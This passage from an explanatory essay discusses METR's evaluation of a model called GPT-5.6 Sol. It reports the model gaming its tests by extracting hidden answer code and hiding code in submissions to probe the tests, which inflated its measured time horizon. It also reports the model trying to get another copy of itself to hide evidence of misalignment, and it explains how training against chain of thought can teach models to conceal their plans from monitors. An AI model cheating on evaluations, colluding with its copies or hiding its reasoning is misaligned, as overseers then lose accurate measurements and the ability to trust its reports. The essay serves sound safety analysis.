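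The model often passed by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, and the estimate depended almost entirely on what to do with those attempts:

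| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. If the model copied an answer, we don't know whether it could have worked the answer out, so counting the attempt as either a failure or a success relies on an assumption. Excluding such attempts avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

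The lucky pencil solution at least came from an attempt to solve the problem. Here the model passed without doing the task that a pass was supposed to measure, much as the teachers in Atlanta did. An assessor who saw only passes and failures would have reported more than 270 hours, over twenty times the figure from METR's usual method.

Even the lower figure depends on METR catching the cheating. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed fact about the model. In the end, METR relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and on the long-term trend, to judge that the model's abilities weren't significantly beyond the state of the art. Those scores are outcomes too, so the same question could arise about how the model achieved them. (OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before METR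 could publish it. METR says that it didn't change any conclusions as a result.)

### How rewarding the reasoning can spoil the evidence

One way to catch cheating is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. If a model writes that it plans to look for the hidden tests, a monitor can spot the plan. But penalising such plans during training can make the chain of thought less useful as evidence.

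In the earlier example, a reviewer found nothing wrong with 90% of the sound method's solutions and 20% of the shortcut's, so a clean solution was good evidence for the sound method. Now suppose engineers also reward the model for solutions that look clean. The model can get more reward by using the sound method more often, or by keeping the shortcut and writing better-looking working. The reward is the same either way. If the shortcut's solutions also come to look clean 90% of the time, clean working becomes another outcome that both methods produce equally often. A clean solution then multiplies the odds of the sound method by 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the reviewer learns nothing from it about which method the model used.

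This can be avoided by basing the reward on something a model can't fake with style, as Kim and colleagues did when they checked chess analysis against Stockfish. No comparable program can check whether a model has stated its intentions honestly, so penalising suspicious thoughts is especially likely to teach the model to hide them.

METR therefore credits OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the automated graders in its reinforcement learning don't have access to it. This removes the most direct pressure on a model to hide its plans. It doesn't guarantee that the chain of thought is accurate, because rewarding the answer still changes the parameters that produce the reasoning. The reasoning can then stop matching the answer, as it did in Kim and colleagues' chess models.

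METR found some of GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour reassuring. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring had found incidents that included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. METR reasons that if OpenAI could detect this, it would probably also detect worse behaviour, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR might become more worried if future models show far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

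METR treats bad signs as reassuring and good signs as worrying, but evidence could still satisfy it, because its argument is about how the good signs came about. A clean record is good evidence if a misbehaving model would probably have left traces, and poor evidence if training has taught such models to leave none. METR thinks an ordinary evaluation before release can't distinguish these cases, because outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to examine how the model came to have its clean record, which the record itself doesn't show.
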